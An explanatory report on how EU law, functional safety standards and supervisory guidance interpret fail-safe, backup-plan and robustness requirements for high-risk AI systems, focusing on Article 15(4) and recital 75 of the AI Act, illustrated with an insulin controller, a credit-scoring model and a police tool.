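# How regulators interpret fail-safe and backup-plan requirements for AI systems

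## Ways a system can respond to failure, and the laws that address them

Fail-safe and backup-plan requirements are legal rules that require the maker or user of a technical system to decide in advance what happens when it fails. For artificial intelligence (AI), they come mainly from the European Union's AI Act, the functional safety standards that engineers apply to machinery, medical device regulation, and the law on the resilience of financial firms. These sources differ on what a system should do when it fails, partly because lawmakers and engineers wrote them for different machines and to protect different people.

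The obvious response to a failure is to switch the system off. How well that works varies a great deal, as four examples show.

A robot arm works beside a person on a factory line. A camera and a machine-learning model (a program that derives its behaviour from example data) detect when the person comes close, and the arm slows down. If the arm stops, the factory loses money but the worker is unhurt, unless the arm was pinning their hand when it stopped.

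An insulin controller reads a glucose sensor under the skin of someone with type 1 diabetes and sets the dose that a pump delivers. If the controller and pump stop delivering insulin, the wearer's blood sugar climbs to a dangerous level over several hours. But if the controller keeps running on a faulty sensor reading, it can deliver an overdose, which may kill faster.

A bank's credit-scoring model gives each loan applicant a number that estimates the chance of repayment. If the model stops, no one is physically injured, but applications pile up, staff assess some of them by hand, and a long outage leaves customers unable to borrow. The model also poses a risk when it is working normally. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview page on the law, counts credit scoring among the high-risk uses because a score can prevent someone from getting a loan.

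The last example is a police tool that estimates whether a crime report is false. AESIA, Spain's agency for the supervision of AI, uses it as a running example in its guide to robustness. The agency reasons that the provider has to keep the tool available because citizens must be able to report a crime at any station at any time. But an officer can take down a report without the tool, so stopping it need only delay the sorting of reports. A truthful victim may be harmed more if the tool marks their report as false than if the tool is stopped.

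### Stopping, switching and carrying on

Designers can choose from roughly five responses to failure. The system can stop. It can switch to a simpler method, as when an insulin pump returns to a fixed hourly rate that a doctor set beforehand. It can hand over to a person, such as a loan officer. It can run in a reduced mode, as when a robot arm moves slowly enough to give people time to move away. Or it can continue on a spare, such as a second server with a copy of the same software.

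Engineers call a system *fail-safe* if it is designed to enter a *safe state* when it fails, often by stopping. In a safe state, the hazard is absent or the risk is acceptable. A *fail-operational* system keeps performing its function after a failure, fully or in part. *Reduced operation* means continuing to run with fewer functions, at lower speed or within tighter limits. A fail-safe design is usually enough for the robot arm. An airliner's flight controls have to be fail-operational because they can't be switched off safely in flight. The insulin controller falls between the two because its wearer can survive only a short pause.

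*Technical redundancy* means having more than one way to perform a function, so that the function is still available if one of them fails. Redundancy can help a system stop as well as keep running. Many machines have two separate circuits that can each cut power to the motor, so one broken relay cannot prevent an emergency stop. A *backup plan* is a prepared substitute (a copy, a simpler method or a person) that takes over when the main system fails, and a *fallback* is either the switch to that substitute or the substitute itself. The AI Act does not clearly separate these ideas. Its operative sentence, which appears in *Article 15*, the European Commission's online edition of the provision, lists both backup and fail-safe plans under technical redundancy.

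Redundancy is vulnerable to *common-cause failure*, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent parts at once. In AESIA's example, the police tool runs in several data centres with duplicate storage and application servers, and a release program tests each new version before distributing it across them. A power cut in one building will not interrupt the service, but a flaw that the tests miss will reach every building.

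### Failures that nobody notices

Each of these responses requires someone or something to notice that the system has failed. A crash is easy to notice, but systems can fail in other ways. In *Dependability and its Threats*, Avizienis, Laprie and Randell define a service failure as an event in which the delivered service departs from correct service, meaning service that does what the system is for. They say this can happen either because the system does not comply with its specification or because the specification did not adequately describe the system's function.

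The second cause closely fits machine learning. A credit model can accurately reproduce the patterns in the loans it was trained on, pass every test its developers wrote, and still make wrong predictions about this year's applicants.

A visible failure ends the output: the screen goes blank or the motor loses power. A silent failure leaves the output flowing, plausible in form and wrong in content, with no alarm. (The word causes some confusion, because engineers also call a component "fail-silent" if it stops sending output when it detects a fault. That is the visible kind.)

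The usual problem with machine learning is silent failure. If the servers running a model crash, an ordinary backup can take over. But the model will typically return a score for any input in the right format, even for an applicant unlike anyone in its training data, and the score doesn't show whether it is wrong.

AESIA's guide describes two ways in which an accurate model can become less accurate over time. In data drift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, for example when a bank that used to lend to salaried employees starts to receive applications from the self-employed. In model drift, the relationship between the inputs and the outcome the model predicts, P(Y|X), changes, so the same inputs now lead to different outcomes. For example, people with the same job and income might default more often after interest rates rise. Neither change produces an error message. In the agency's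 example, the provider of the police tool assumes that drift will happen and lets officers record the correct answer when the tool gets a report wrong, so that future versions can learn from it.

The true outcome also tends to become known late. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only after months or years, and it never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Where the true outcome is missing, the guide suggests methods that estimate a model's accuracy from its own confidence. That seems a reasonable stopgap, though slightly circular, since drift can make a model's predictions wrong while its confidence stays high.

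Missing data can do the same damage without any drift. The guide's other example is a tool that ranks employees for promotion using several company databases. If some of an employee's information never arrives, the tool still ranks everybody, and people with incomplete records may lose out. The provider in the example adds two remedies. The tool lists the employees about whom it holds less information than average, so that staff can fill the gaps, and it produces an alternative ranking that estimates the missing values. Unlike switching to a spare server, both remedies start from a check on the data, and testing whether the program is running would not replace that check.

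A backup that starts only after a crash will never start if the system keeps running but produces wrong scores. A second copy of the same model will repeat those scores, because the model's error is a common cause of failure in both copies. A backup against silent failure has to differ from the model it replaces, and something outside the model has to trigger it, such as a fixed ceiling on the insulin dose or an officer who rereads a sample of the reports.

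### The four bodies of rules

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) regulates AI systems largely according to their use. Its full product requirements apply to *high-risk AI systems*. These are systems that have a sensitive use listed in the Act, serve as a safety part of a regulated product, or are such a product themselves. The Act binds the *provider*, who develops a system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, who uses it in their own work. It protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety, which is why it covers credit models and police tools. The Act uses *robustness* to mean resilience to unintended errors, faults and inconsistencies, as distinct from attacks.

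Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on a control system working correctly. Its standards come mainly from the International Electrotechnical Commission and the International Organization for Standardization. They are not legally binding by themselves, but manufacturers use them to comply with machinery law. In the EU, that law is the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, which mainly protects people near the machine and replaces an older directive in January 2027.

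Medical device rules, mainly Regulation (EU) 2017/745 in the EU, require manufacturers to protect patients. Because a patient may depend on a device from hour to hour, these rules and their standards cover which functions must continue after a fault as well as which must stop.

Financial resilience laws bind banks, insurers and other financial firms, and to a lesser degree their technology suppliers. The EU has the Digital Operational Resilience Act, and the United Kingdom has similar rules. Both aim for *operational resilience*, the ability to keep delivering important services through disruption, and both apply whether or not the technology involves AI.

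Two of these laws can apply to the same system. The AI Act covers a bank's credit-scoring model to protect applicants, while financial law covers it to protect continuity of service. If a fault makes the scores unfair, the AI Act could give the bank a reason to halt the model, but its duty of continuity is a reason to keep it running.

### How EU product law works

The AI Act, the Machinery Regulation and the medical device rules all set broad "essential requirements", such as the AI Act's demand for an appropriate level of robustness, and leave the technical detail to standards. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that the Commission asks the European standards organisations to draft those standards, then assesses the result and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The document is then a *harmonised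 standard*, and authorities presume that a product that follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity").

Following a harmonised standard is generally voluntary, and a manufacturer may prove compliance another way. But the presumption of conformity that comes with following one is valuable in practice, so the committees of engineers who write the standards will decide much of what a phrase like "fail-safe plan" requires. The JRC adds that a standard must state verifiable requirements to confer this presumption, and that guidance and recommendations alone are not enough.

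The JRC also points out that existing international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using the AI, whereas standards for the Act must address risks to individuals. For example, a backup server lets a bank keep lending but doesn't help an applicant whom the model has scored wrongly.

Before a product goes on sale, it must pass a *conformity assessment*, the procedure that shows whether it meets the legal requirements. Depending on the product, the manufacturer does this alone or brings in a *notified body*, an independent organisation designated by an EU state. The manufacturer then applies the CE mark, and public authorities can inspect the product after it goes on the market. BSI's *Updated guidance on implementation of EU product rules* lists these same elements for medical devices.

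Under financial law's resilience rules, a bank's supervisor monitors the bank itself, year after year, and can ask how it would cope if its credit model went down. The rules do not require the bank to get a certificate for the model.

### When the AI Act's high-risk rules apply

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), commonly the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed them. It has been in force since 27 July 2026 and sets two dates:

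- 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists in its Annex III (originally 2 August 2026);
- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which Annex I covers (originally 2 August 2027).

The recitals give late standards and slow preparation by national authorities as the reasons. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, lists only one harmonised standard published by then, on quality management.

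The credit model and the police tool fall under the 2027 date. The insulin controller falls under the 2028 date, and because medical devices remain in Section A of Annex I, the Act will apply to it directly, alongside the medical device rules. However, the Commission may limit particular AI Act duties, including robustness, where sectoral rules are equivalent, and it must specify those cases by 2 August 2027.

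Most of the EU AI Act no longer applies directly to the robot arm, because the European Union moved machinery to Section B of the Act's Annex I. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and those must apply by 2 August 2028.

The same amendments redefined "safety component", the term that decides whether AI inside a product can be high-risk. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, or if its failure or malfunction would endanger people or property. Software that only improves the arm's efficiency does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A manufacturer that puts AI in a product therefore has to consider what would happen if the AI failed in order to determine which rules apply.

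If a provider lawfully placed a system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply to it only after a significant change to its design. Further units of the same type and model share that exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The 2030 date appears in the paragraph on systems already on the market, although the law firm Cooley presents it as the deadline for public-sector systems in general. If it covers only systems already on the market, a police tool that first goes on sale in 2028 has to comply from the start.

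## What the EU AI Act says about fail-safe and backup plans

The operative text of the AI Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans only once, in Article 15(4), and does not require anyone to have one. The paragraph uses "shall" for duties and "may" for suggestions, and it mentions these plans under "may".

Under the EU AI Act, high-risk AI systems "shall be as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings, particularly those caused by interaction with people or other systems. For the credit model, this covers a crash in the scoring software, a loan officer who types a monthly salary into the annual income field, and a data supplier that changes its file format without warning.

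The next sentence, also binding, requires technical and organisational measures to make the system resilient. It doesn't name who must take them, but Article 16 makes the provider responsible for the system's compliance. However, the provider can't carry out some organisational measures itself. A company that sells a credit model, for example, can't schedule the bank's staff to assess loans by hand during an outage. Article 14 addresses the same problem for human oversight by letting the provider specify measures for the deployer to carry out, and a manual fallback would presumably work the same way.

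The Act then switches to permissive wording, under which robustness "may be achieved" through technical redundancy, which "may include" backup or fail-safe plans. Redundancy is therefore one route to robustness, and the plans are examples of redundancy. A provider with neither kind of plan doesn't break the Act for that reason alone, but it must still make the system resilient by other means. A spare server doesn't prove compliance either, because it does nothing about input errors such as the mistyped salary. The short, non-binding summary above the article in the European Commission's online edition doesn't mention the plans.

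Article 15(4) ends by requiring developers of systems that keep learning after they go on sale to deal with feedback loops, in which biased outputs shape the system's later inputs. For example, a credit model that retrains only on the loans it approved could easily create such a loop. Feedback loops are the only silent failure that Article 15(4) specifically mentions, and a spare copy or an emergency stop would do little to reveal them.

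### Recital 75 and safe interruption

The Act doesn't define a fail-safe plan. It comes closest in recital 75, part of the preamble in which the lawmakers explain their reasons. The English text (Future of Life Institute, *Recital 75*) gives the example of mechanisms that let a system "safely interrupt its operation (fail-safe plans)" when certain anomalies appear or when it runs outside predetermined boundaries.

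The recital equates fail-safe plans with stopping, but the article lists them under redundancy, which is normally a way to keep a function going. To include a fail-safe plan, the manufacturer of the insulin controller might follow the article and fit a second glucose sensor so that dosing can continue. Under the recital, it would instead make the controller stop dosing when a reading jumps implausibly.

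The passages also differ in emphasis. Article 15(1) requires systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, which is hard for a system that halts at every anomaly. The recital focuses on preventing harmful or undesirable behaviour, and a halted system does no harm unless someone was relying on it. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) conclude in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that robustness demands resilience against disruptions of performance, which fits continued operation better than stopping.

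The EU's Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a law's preamble, which contains its recitals, has no binding legal force and cannot justify departing from the law's provisions. In *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005), it added that a preamble cannot support a reading clearly contrary to the wording of those provisions. But judges do use recitals to interpret unclear terms, and "fail-safe plan" is unclear. Recital 75 could therefore persuade a court that a fail-safe plan is a planned stop, but not that every provider must have one.

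The two passages can be read together, since a safe stop can itself depend on redundancy, as when an emergency stop has duplicate circuits. On this reading, a backup plan keeps the function going, a fail-safe plan ends it safely, and each needs a second means of doing so. This doesn't fit every safe stop. A credit program that produces no score when the income field is empty has interrupted its operation safely without any redundancy. But such a check would still count as a technical measure under the opening duty of Article 15(4), so the provider is no worse off if it doesn't qualify as redundancy.

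In practice, the harder part of applying the recital is setting its triggers, because someone has to decide in advance which anomalies matter and where the boundaries lie. For the credit model, a boundary might be the range of incomes and occupations in the training data. Recital 73, on human oversight, similarly refers to built-in constraints that the system itself cannot override. Such limits can catch silent failures that a spare server would miss, but neither recital explains how to set them.

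### Other language versions

All 24 language versions of the Act are equally authentic. When they differ, the Court of Justice compares them and considers the purpose and general scheme of the law.

The French version, available from the French Senate, uses "mesures de sécurité après défaillance" (safety measures after a failure) in both the article and the recital. The same mismatch therefore appears in French, so it can't be a slip in the English. The Spanish article, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2024), uses "copias de seguridad o planes de prevención contra fallos". The first term is everyday Spanish for backup copies of data, and the second means plans to prevent failures, whereas the French measures come after one. The German recital, as reproduced by the University of Potsdam (2025), calls fail-safe plans "Störungssicherheitspläne", roughly plans for security against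 disruptions, which on its own sounds more like continuing to operate than stopping.

These differences matter less than they might, because neither the French nor the Spanish article makes the plans compulsory. Both introduce the plans with "such as", which presents them as examples slightly more clearly than the English "may include". But the differences weaken any argument that relies on the engineering meaning of "fail-safe", since the translators evidently did not treat it as a fixed technical term. The Spanish sentence, read literally, describes regular data backups.

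### From the 2019 guidelines to the final text

The idea of a fallback plan is older than the Act, as Nolte and colleagues note. In its 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which the Commission had appointed, recommended safeguards that enable a "fallback plan". For example, the system could switch from a statistical to a rule-based procedure, or it could ask for a human operator before continuing.

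Both examples suit machine learning well. A rule-based credit check, such as refusing any loan whose repayments would exceed 40% of the applicant's income, is cruder than a model but unlikely to make the same mistakes. A loan officer who hasn't seen the model's score is also unlikely to make them.

The Commission's legislative proposal of April 2021 included neither example. Its draft of Article 15 already had the final wording of the sentence on technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. These are terms from conventional engineering, where the usual concern is a broken part. The proposal's recital on robustness did not mention fail-safe plans or interruption. Lawmakers added an explanation of both to the recital during the negotiations but left the sentence in the article unchanged, which probably accounts for the mismatch between the two.

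The opening duty changed more. The Commission proposed that high-risk systems "shall be resilient". In June 2023 the European Parliament changed this to "as resilient as possible" and added the technical and organisational measures. It also wanted providers to achieve robustness with input, where necessary, from the "user" (the earlier term for deployer). The final text of 2024 keeps the new standard and the measures but omits the user's input, although a manual fallback plan needs it.

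### "As resilient as possible" and the "appropriate level"

It is unclear whether Parliament's change made the duty stricter or looser. "Shall be resilient" sounds absolute, and no machine-learning model could satisfy it literally, since some inputs will always produce errors. "As possible" allows for such errors, but it also suggests that a provider must keep improving the system until no further improvement is possible, which is a demanding standard for a company that sells a tool for sorting crime reports.

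Nolte and colleagues point out a further difficulty, that Article 15(1) requires only an "appropriate level" of robustness. That level may be well below the highest possible. Reading Article 15(4) as requiring the technical maximum would leave the word "appropriate" with no effect on robustness, while reading it as requiring only an appropriate level would make Parliament's words redundant.

Articles 8 and 9, which govern how providers meet all the high-risk requirements, help clarify how much providers must do. Article 8 requires providers to take account of the system's intended purpose, the generally acknowledged state of the art and the results of their risk management. Recital 64 adds that their measures should be proportionate as well as effective. This is hard to reconcile with a duty to take every possible precaution, since a credit model's provider, for example, could always rent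 another data centre.

Article 9, on risk management, requires the provider to identify risks, eliminate or reduce them through design as far as technically feasible, and control what remains until the residual risk is acceptable. The provider must also balance the Act's requirements against each other. For example, a credit model that sends every unusual applicant to manual review will make fewer errors but leave more self-employed people waiting for a decision.

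The most workable reading is probably that "appropriate" sets the level a system has to reach, given its purpose and risks, while the stricter phrase, "as resilient as possible", means the provider can't ignore feasible improvements. For example, a provider that could reject empty income fields with a few lines of code would struggle to defend not doing so, even if the model's overall error rate were reasonably low.

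This also means an optional plan can become compulsory in a particular case. For example, a risk analysis might show that a crash of the insulin controller could kill the wearer, and that the pump could return to a fixed hourly rate. It would be hard to call the residual risk acceptable without that fallback. Article 9 would then require it, even though the wording of Article 15(4) is permissive.

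Nolte and colleagues also argue for assessing robustness component by component. The Act regulates AI systems, but machine-learning researchers mostly test models, which are only one part of a system. The insulin controller also depends on a sensor, a radio link and a pump. Testing the model alone would not show what happens when the radio link drops, and a single score for the whole system would not show which part needs a backup.

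Article 9 partly supports this approach, because it requires the residual risk to be acceptable for each hazard as well as overall. But a single hazard, such as an overdose, can involve several components, and engineers who test each one separately may miss a common-cause failure. Article 15(4) also covers errors that come from interaction with other systems, which no isolated test will reveal. It therefore seems sensible to test components in addition to the whole system, rather than instead of it.

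Providers also face a practical obstacle because they often buy components from other companies. Article 25 requires the supplier and the provider to specify the necessary information and technical access in a written agreement. It exempts suppliers that publish components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The 2026 amendments, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), help companies that become the new provider of an existing system by changing it. The original provider must, where relevant, tell them about "known limitations and failure modes", unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

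### Duties to stop

Article 14(4)(e) deals more directly with stopping a high-risk system. The provider must enable the person overseeing the system, as appropriate and proportionate, to intervene in its operation or to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The English text uses the engineers' term "safe state" here, but the French and Spanish versions have no equivalent noun and require only that the system stop safely ("de manière sécurisée", "de forma segura"). The difference could matter for the insulin controller. A pump can stop safely, with no last-second overdose, but not remain in a safe state for long, because the danger to its wearer grows while it is stopped.

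Parliament tried to deal with such cases in its 2023 text, which included an exception to the stop function where human interference would increase the risks or impair performance. The final Act has no such exception, so a provider that wants to omit or restrict the stop button has to rely on the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate". That phrase seems broad enough to cover a device that cannot stop safely, though the provider would have to justify its choice.

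A stop button is useful only if someone knows when to press it, so the same paragraph also requires the provider to enable overseers to detect anomalies and to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output too readily. Recital 75 describes an interruption that the system starts by itself, so it can work when nobody is watching. Manual and automatic interruption complement each other, and the Act does not rank them.

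Article 26(5) requires the deployer to suspend use of the system if it has reason to believe that the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions. The deployer must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without delay. A "risk" here means a danger to health, safety or fundamental rights beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's intended purpose.

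This duty has no exception for cases in which suspension would itself cause harm. The definition of risk leaves some room to weigh that harm, since people may reasonably accept more danger from a device that keeps someone alive than from a tool that sorts paperwork. The Act also does not treat people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers, so a patient wearing a dangerous insulin controller at home would not have to suspend its use, though a hospital would.

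Article 26 makes allowances for two kinds of deployer. Police forces need not pass on sensitive operational data, but they still have to suspend use. Banks that follow the internal governance rules of financial law automatically satisfy the duty to monitor the system. The wording covers only monitoring, so a bank would apparently still have to suspend its credit model if it had reason to believe the model was unlawfully harming applicants.

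Under Article 20, the provider has a separate duty to act if it has reason to consider that a system on the market does not comply with the Act. It must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate. Correction may allow the provider to repair the system without taking it away from users. Disabling is easier for software than for most products, since the provider of an online police tool, for example, could switch it off in every station at once.

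### When stopping causes the harm

The definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49) covers some of the harm that a stoppage can cause. An incident or malfunction is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a person's death, serious harm to a person's health, serious harm to property or the environment, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

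Infrastructure gives the clearest example of how the definition of a serious incident affects fail-safe plans. An AI system that helps to balance an electricity grid and shuts itself down when it detects an anomaly has done what recital 75 describes. But if the shutdown permanently disables part of the grid, it may well be a serious incident. Disruption to infrastructure must be "irreversible" to count, so a blackout that ends after an hour would probably not qualify unless someone came to harm.

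The reporting deadlines suggest how seriously lawmakers took such disruptions. Article 73 generally gives the provider up to 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if a person has died and two days if the incident has disrupted critical infrastructure in this way.

The 2021 proposal would have required users to interrupt the system after any serious incident. Article 26(5) of the final Act requires deployers to report the incident, but to interrupt the system only if they also have reason to think that continued use may present a risk. This change is sensible when the incident was a stoppage, because an order to stop would prolong it.

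### The 2026 definition of "safety component"

For AI inside a regulated product, these duties often depend on whether the AI is a "safety component". The 2026 amendments narrow only part of that term's definition, although Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component* and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) both describe them as narrowing the term.

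Under the original text, a component could qualify as a safety component either because it served a safety function or because its failure would be dangerous. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) keeps both routes but ties the first to the component's intended purpose, which the provider determines. Recital 7 explains that the old definition was too unclear for providers to apply and risked making too many systems high-risk.

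However, a provider cannot avoid the rules just by saying its product has no safety purpose. AI software that adjusts how fast a lift's doors close only to save time would still be a safety component if a malfunction could close them on a passenger.

The rules are less clear when only property is at risk. A new paragraph in Article 6 excludes AI that serves solely for purposes such as convenience or efficiency. The next paragraph brings back systems whose failure would endanger "health and safety", but it doesn't mention property, which the main definition does. Software that tunes a boiler in an unstaffed building might fall into this gap. *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, treats danger to property as sufficient, which fits the main definition better than the new paragraph.

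The definition also leaves open whether to judge a failure with or without the safeguards around the component. Suppose the lift has an ordinary light sensor that reopens the doors whenever something blocks them. A fault in the AI may then endanger nobody, and the manufacturer could argue that the software is not a safety component. If authorities accepted this, a good fail-safe device outside the AI would exempt the AI from the high-risk rules, including the duty to make it resilient. Manufacturers would have a reason to build such safeguards, but nobody would check them under the AI Act, so any check would have to come from the lift's own safety rules.

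## How supervisors and researchers have read the wording so far

Article 96 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to write guidelines on how to apply Articles 8 to 15, which include the robustness rules. The Commission had not done so by May 2026. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published that month, only help companies decide whether a system is high-risk. The draft's general part, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), leaves the requirements themselves to later guidelines.

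The technical standards are late as well. The Commission asked for them in May 2023, and the European standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline. The standard that will probably matter most for fail-safe plans, a draft on accuracy and robustness called prEN 18229-2, was still in development in October 2026.

Until these texts are published, providers have to rely on non-binding interpretations. These differ on whether a fail-safe plan should stop a system or keep it available, and some include both aims without noting the difference.

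### Spain's robustness guide

AESIA's *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025) is the robustness guide that features the police tool and the promotion system. It grew out of Spain's pilot "sandbox", where companies and authorities try out the Act's requirements together. The edition of 10 December 2025 predates the 2026 amendments, and the agency planned to update it once they passed. The English translation is awkward, so its exact phrasing deserves less weight than its structure.

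In the preamble, AESIA quotes recital 75 and concludes that a system must be ready to interrupt its operation in a controlled way if its robustness cannot be adequately guaranteed. AESIA thus treats safe interruption as a requirement, although the recital mentions it only as an example of a technical solution.

Section 4.2 of the guide, on resistance to errors, describes how the interruption would work. The system alerts the people responsible for it when its robustness is compromised. If nobody responds within a time that the provider has established as safe, the system shuts down automatically.

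Shutting down after an unanswered alert would suit the police tool. If the tool suddenly started to mark far more reports as false and no supervisor answered the alert, it would switch itself off and officers would read the reports themselves. This approach suits the insulin controller less well, because a sleeping wearer is quite likely to miss an alert, and a shutdown would then leave them without insulin unless the pump returned to its fixed hourly rate.

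AESIA doesn't say how long the safe period should be. The provider would have to work it out from how quickly harm builds up, which might take hours for a queue of crime reports and minutes for an insulin overdose. The guide mentions AI-controlled insulin pumps in another context, where it says that the dose has to stay within the manufacturer's recommended limits. A fixed limit like this works even if no one is awake.

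Section 4.3, on redundancy and backup plans, is mostly about keeping the system running. AESIA wants the provider to supply:

- automatic copies of models, algorithms, logs and data, ideally on a second device or in secure cloud hosting;
- tools for recovering all of these after a failure;
- records that show where data came from and whether it has changed;
- mechanisms for the "safe failure" of the same components.

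The guide doesn't explain the last item. Its technical recommendations for the section are to spread the system across several locations, add capacity when demand rises, and track data versions.

The guide therefore covers stopping the system in section 4.2 and keeping it running in section 4.3. A table that matches the Act's provisions to the guide's sections makes this more confusing. It assigns the phrase "fail-safe plans" to section 4.3, but recital 75 uses the phrase to mean automatic shutdown, which is in section 4.2. The two sections also cover provisions with different legal force, since section 4.2 covers the binding duty to be resilient and section 4.3 covers the sentence that says robustness "may" come from redundancy. Yet AESIA says the provider will need to supply the copies and recovery tools, which goes further than the article does.

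The Spanish text of the Act may explain why the agency puts so much emphasis on copies. The article uses the phrase *copias de seguridad*, which a Spanish official would naturally read as data copies. In the English text, "backup" describes a kind of plan and is more likely to suggest a substitute system or a manual procedure.

### Two examples that never stop

Neither of the guide's worked examples on these points ends in a shutdown. In the police tool example, which illustrates section 4.3, the provider uses duplicate sites and servers that scale up automatically when many reports arrive at once, all to keep the tool available. The example includes no condition under which the tool should stop. Elsewhere in the guide, though, AESIA says that classifying a true report as false is especially serious, because the police may then not deal with the report properly.

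The promotion system appears in section 4.2, shortly after the passage on automatic shutdown. It also keeps operating, using its list of incomplete records and its alternative ranking. In a separate example, the provider measures how long each evaluation takes, because an employee whose score arrives late could lose their place in the ranking. If such a delay can harm people, a shutdown halfway through a promotion round could too.

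The guide's other sections support a consistent position. In its advice on technical documentation, AESIA says that a provider that can't guarantee the minimum values for robustness should make it possible to notify a human operator, shut the system down, or both. It also mentions "safety modes", which sounds like reduced operation. On this reading, the system would use its spare sites to keep running through an outage, and would stop or slow down if the quality of its output fell too far.

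But the agency never sets this out in one place, and it doesn't say which response should take priority if they conflict. Suppose the police tool's accuracy collapses during a busy weekend. Under section 4.2 the tool would shut down, while under section 4.3 it would stay available at every station. The conflict is smaller than it looks, because citizens can still file reports when the tool is off. A provider that separated the service from the tool in its risk analysis would probably conclude that only the service has to continue.

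AESIA also describes a different kind of safe failure, based on an approach it calls "safe AI based on suffering". Its premise is that preventing the most tragic outcomes is easier than ensuring that every part of a system always works as expected. Designers following this approach would identify the worst thing that could happen and make the system fail in a less harmful way instead.

For the police tool, the worst outcome might be that officers ignore a genuine victim. A benign failure would be for the tool to treat every doubtful report as true, which would waste some police time. The designer is choosing which kind of mistake the system should make when it has to make one, which involves neither stopping nor redundancy. This works only if one mistake is clearly worse than the other, which is harder to say of a promotion ranking, where moving one employee up moves another down.

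### Why copying a model does not catch wrong answers

If one of the police tool's sites loses power, another can take over within seconds. Officers may not notice, because the second site gives the same answer to a report as the first would have.

For the same reason, the second site is useless as a check. The two answers would agree even when both were wrong, and someone reading an automated comparison might take the agreement as evidence that the answer was right.

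Older copies are somewhat more useful. AESIA recommends keeping track of versions, which lets a provider return to the previous one if an update introduces a fault. The guide also recommends "canary deployment", in which a provider releases a new version to a small group of users first and watches for problems. Both measures help against a bad update but not against drift, because when criminals take up a new kind of fraud, an older model will have been trained on even fewer examples of it than the current one.

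To catch the model's wrong answers, the provider needs a method that works differently from the model. The guide describes a good candidate, although the agency uses it only for testing. The provider of the police tool takes a control group of reports already known to be true or false, counts how often certain words occur in them, and uses the counts to build a simple function that classifies every report in the group correctly. It then compares the function's results with the model's predictions, both for the control group and for other reports.

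The provider could keep running this comparison after release. The function would be unreliable on individual reports, but a sudden increase in disagreements would be a reason to send the alert that section 4.2 requires. The check wouldn't be fully independent, because the function and the model both depend on past reports and could both get a completely new kind of crime wrong.

AESIA also suggests ensemble learning, in which several models contribute to one prediction, and mentions voting as a way to settle disagreements between them. An ensemble is a form of redundancy in the ordinary engineering sense, and it can correct errors that a spare data centre would repeat. But the guide discusses ensembles as part of model design and leaves them out of its section on redundancy.

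### Questions for recruitment tools

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) offers a second interpretation. Academics and staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo turned the Act's requirements into a checklist of 94 items, with 488 questions, for companies that build recruitment tools. Their example is a tool that reads CVs, scores applicants and produces a shortlist, using another company's general-purpose AI model.

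Punzi and colleagues mark the item on redundancy as not legally binding, which fits the article's permissive wording better than the Spanish guide does. The item's first question asks whether the provider has fail-safes or backups to ensure "robust and uninterrupted operation" if a component fails. This is the plainest form of the availability reading, since it treats a fail-safe as a way to keep the system running. The next questions ask where the provider keeps its backups, how it checks that it can restore them, and whether the spare resources could handle peak load.

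The questions about stopping are mostly in the part on human oversight. They cover whether the tool can withhold a score when it is very uncertain or when an applicant is unlike the people it was designed for, whether it suspends itself once uncertainty or risk passes a set threshold, and how the stop button works. A question about record-keeping covers what should happen after the system logs a risk. The suggested response is an automatic freeze on new decisions until a person has reviewed the risk.

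Punzi and colleagues distinguish stopping a system from keeping it running, much as AESIA does, but they put automatic suspension under Article 14 instead of Article 15. This is slightly odd because Article 14 is about enabling people to intervene, whereas recital 75 describes systems that suspend themselves under robustness. A provider that treated the checklist's redundancy questions as a complete account of fail-safe plans would miss automatic suspension.

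The Spanish guide does not cover an issue raised by one of the questions, which is what happens to the cases a system has already processed when a malfunction stops it. Suppose the tool breaks down after scoring 300 of 500 applicants. The recruiter could keep the 300 scores, discard them, or run everyone again later. If the fault began before anyone noticed it, keeping the scores would preserve the errors, and the shutdown would not help the applicants affected. A fail-safe plan for a system that makes decisions about people therefore has to include finding and correcting its recent output, as well as stopping it.

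Relying on another company's model makes all of this harder. Punzi and colleagues point out that the supplier's service may go down, or the supplier may change the model and the same CV may then get a different score. They list version control, fallback mechanisms and monitoring for unusual output as evidence that a provider is prepared.

However, the provider may not know enough to choose these well. Under the Act, the supplier of a general-purpose model gives its full technical documentation only to the authorities, while companies that build on the model receive a shorter version. A recruitment firm that wants a second model as a backup may therefore struggle to find out whether the two models share weaknesses.

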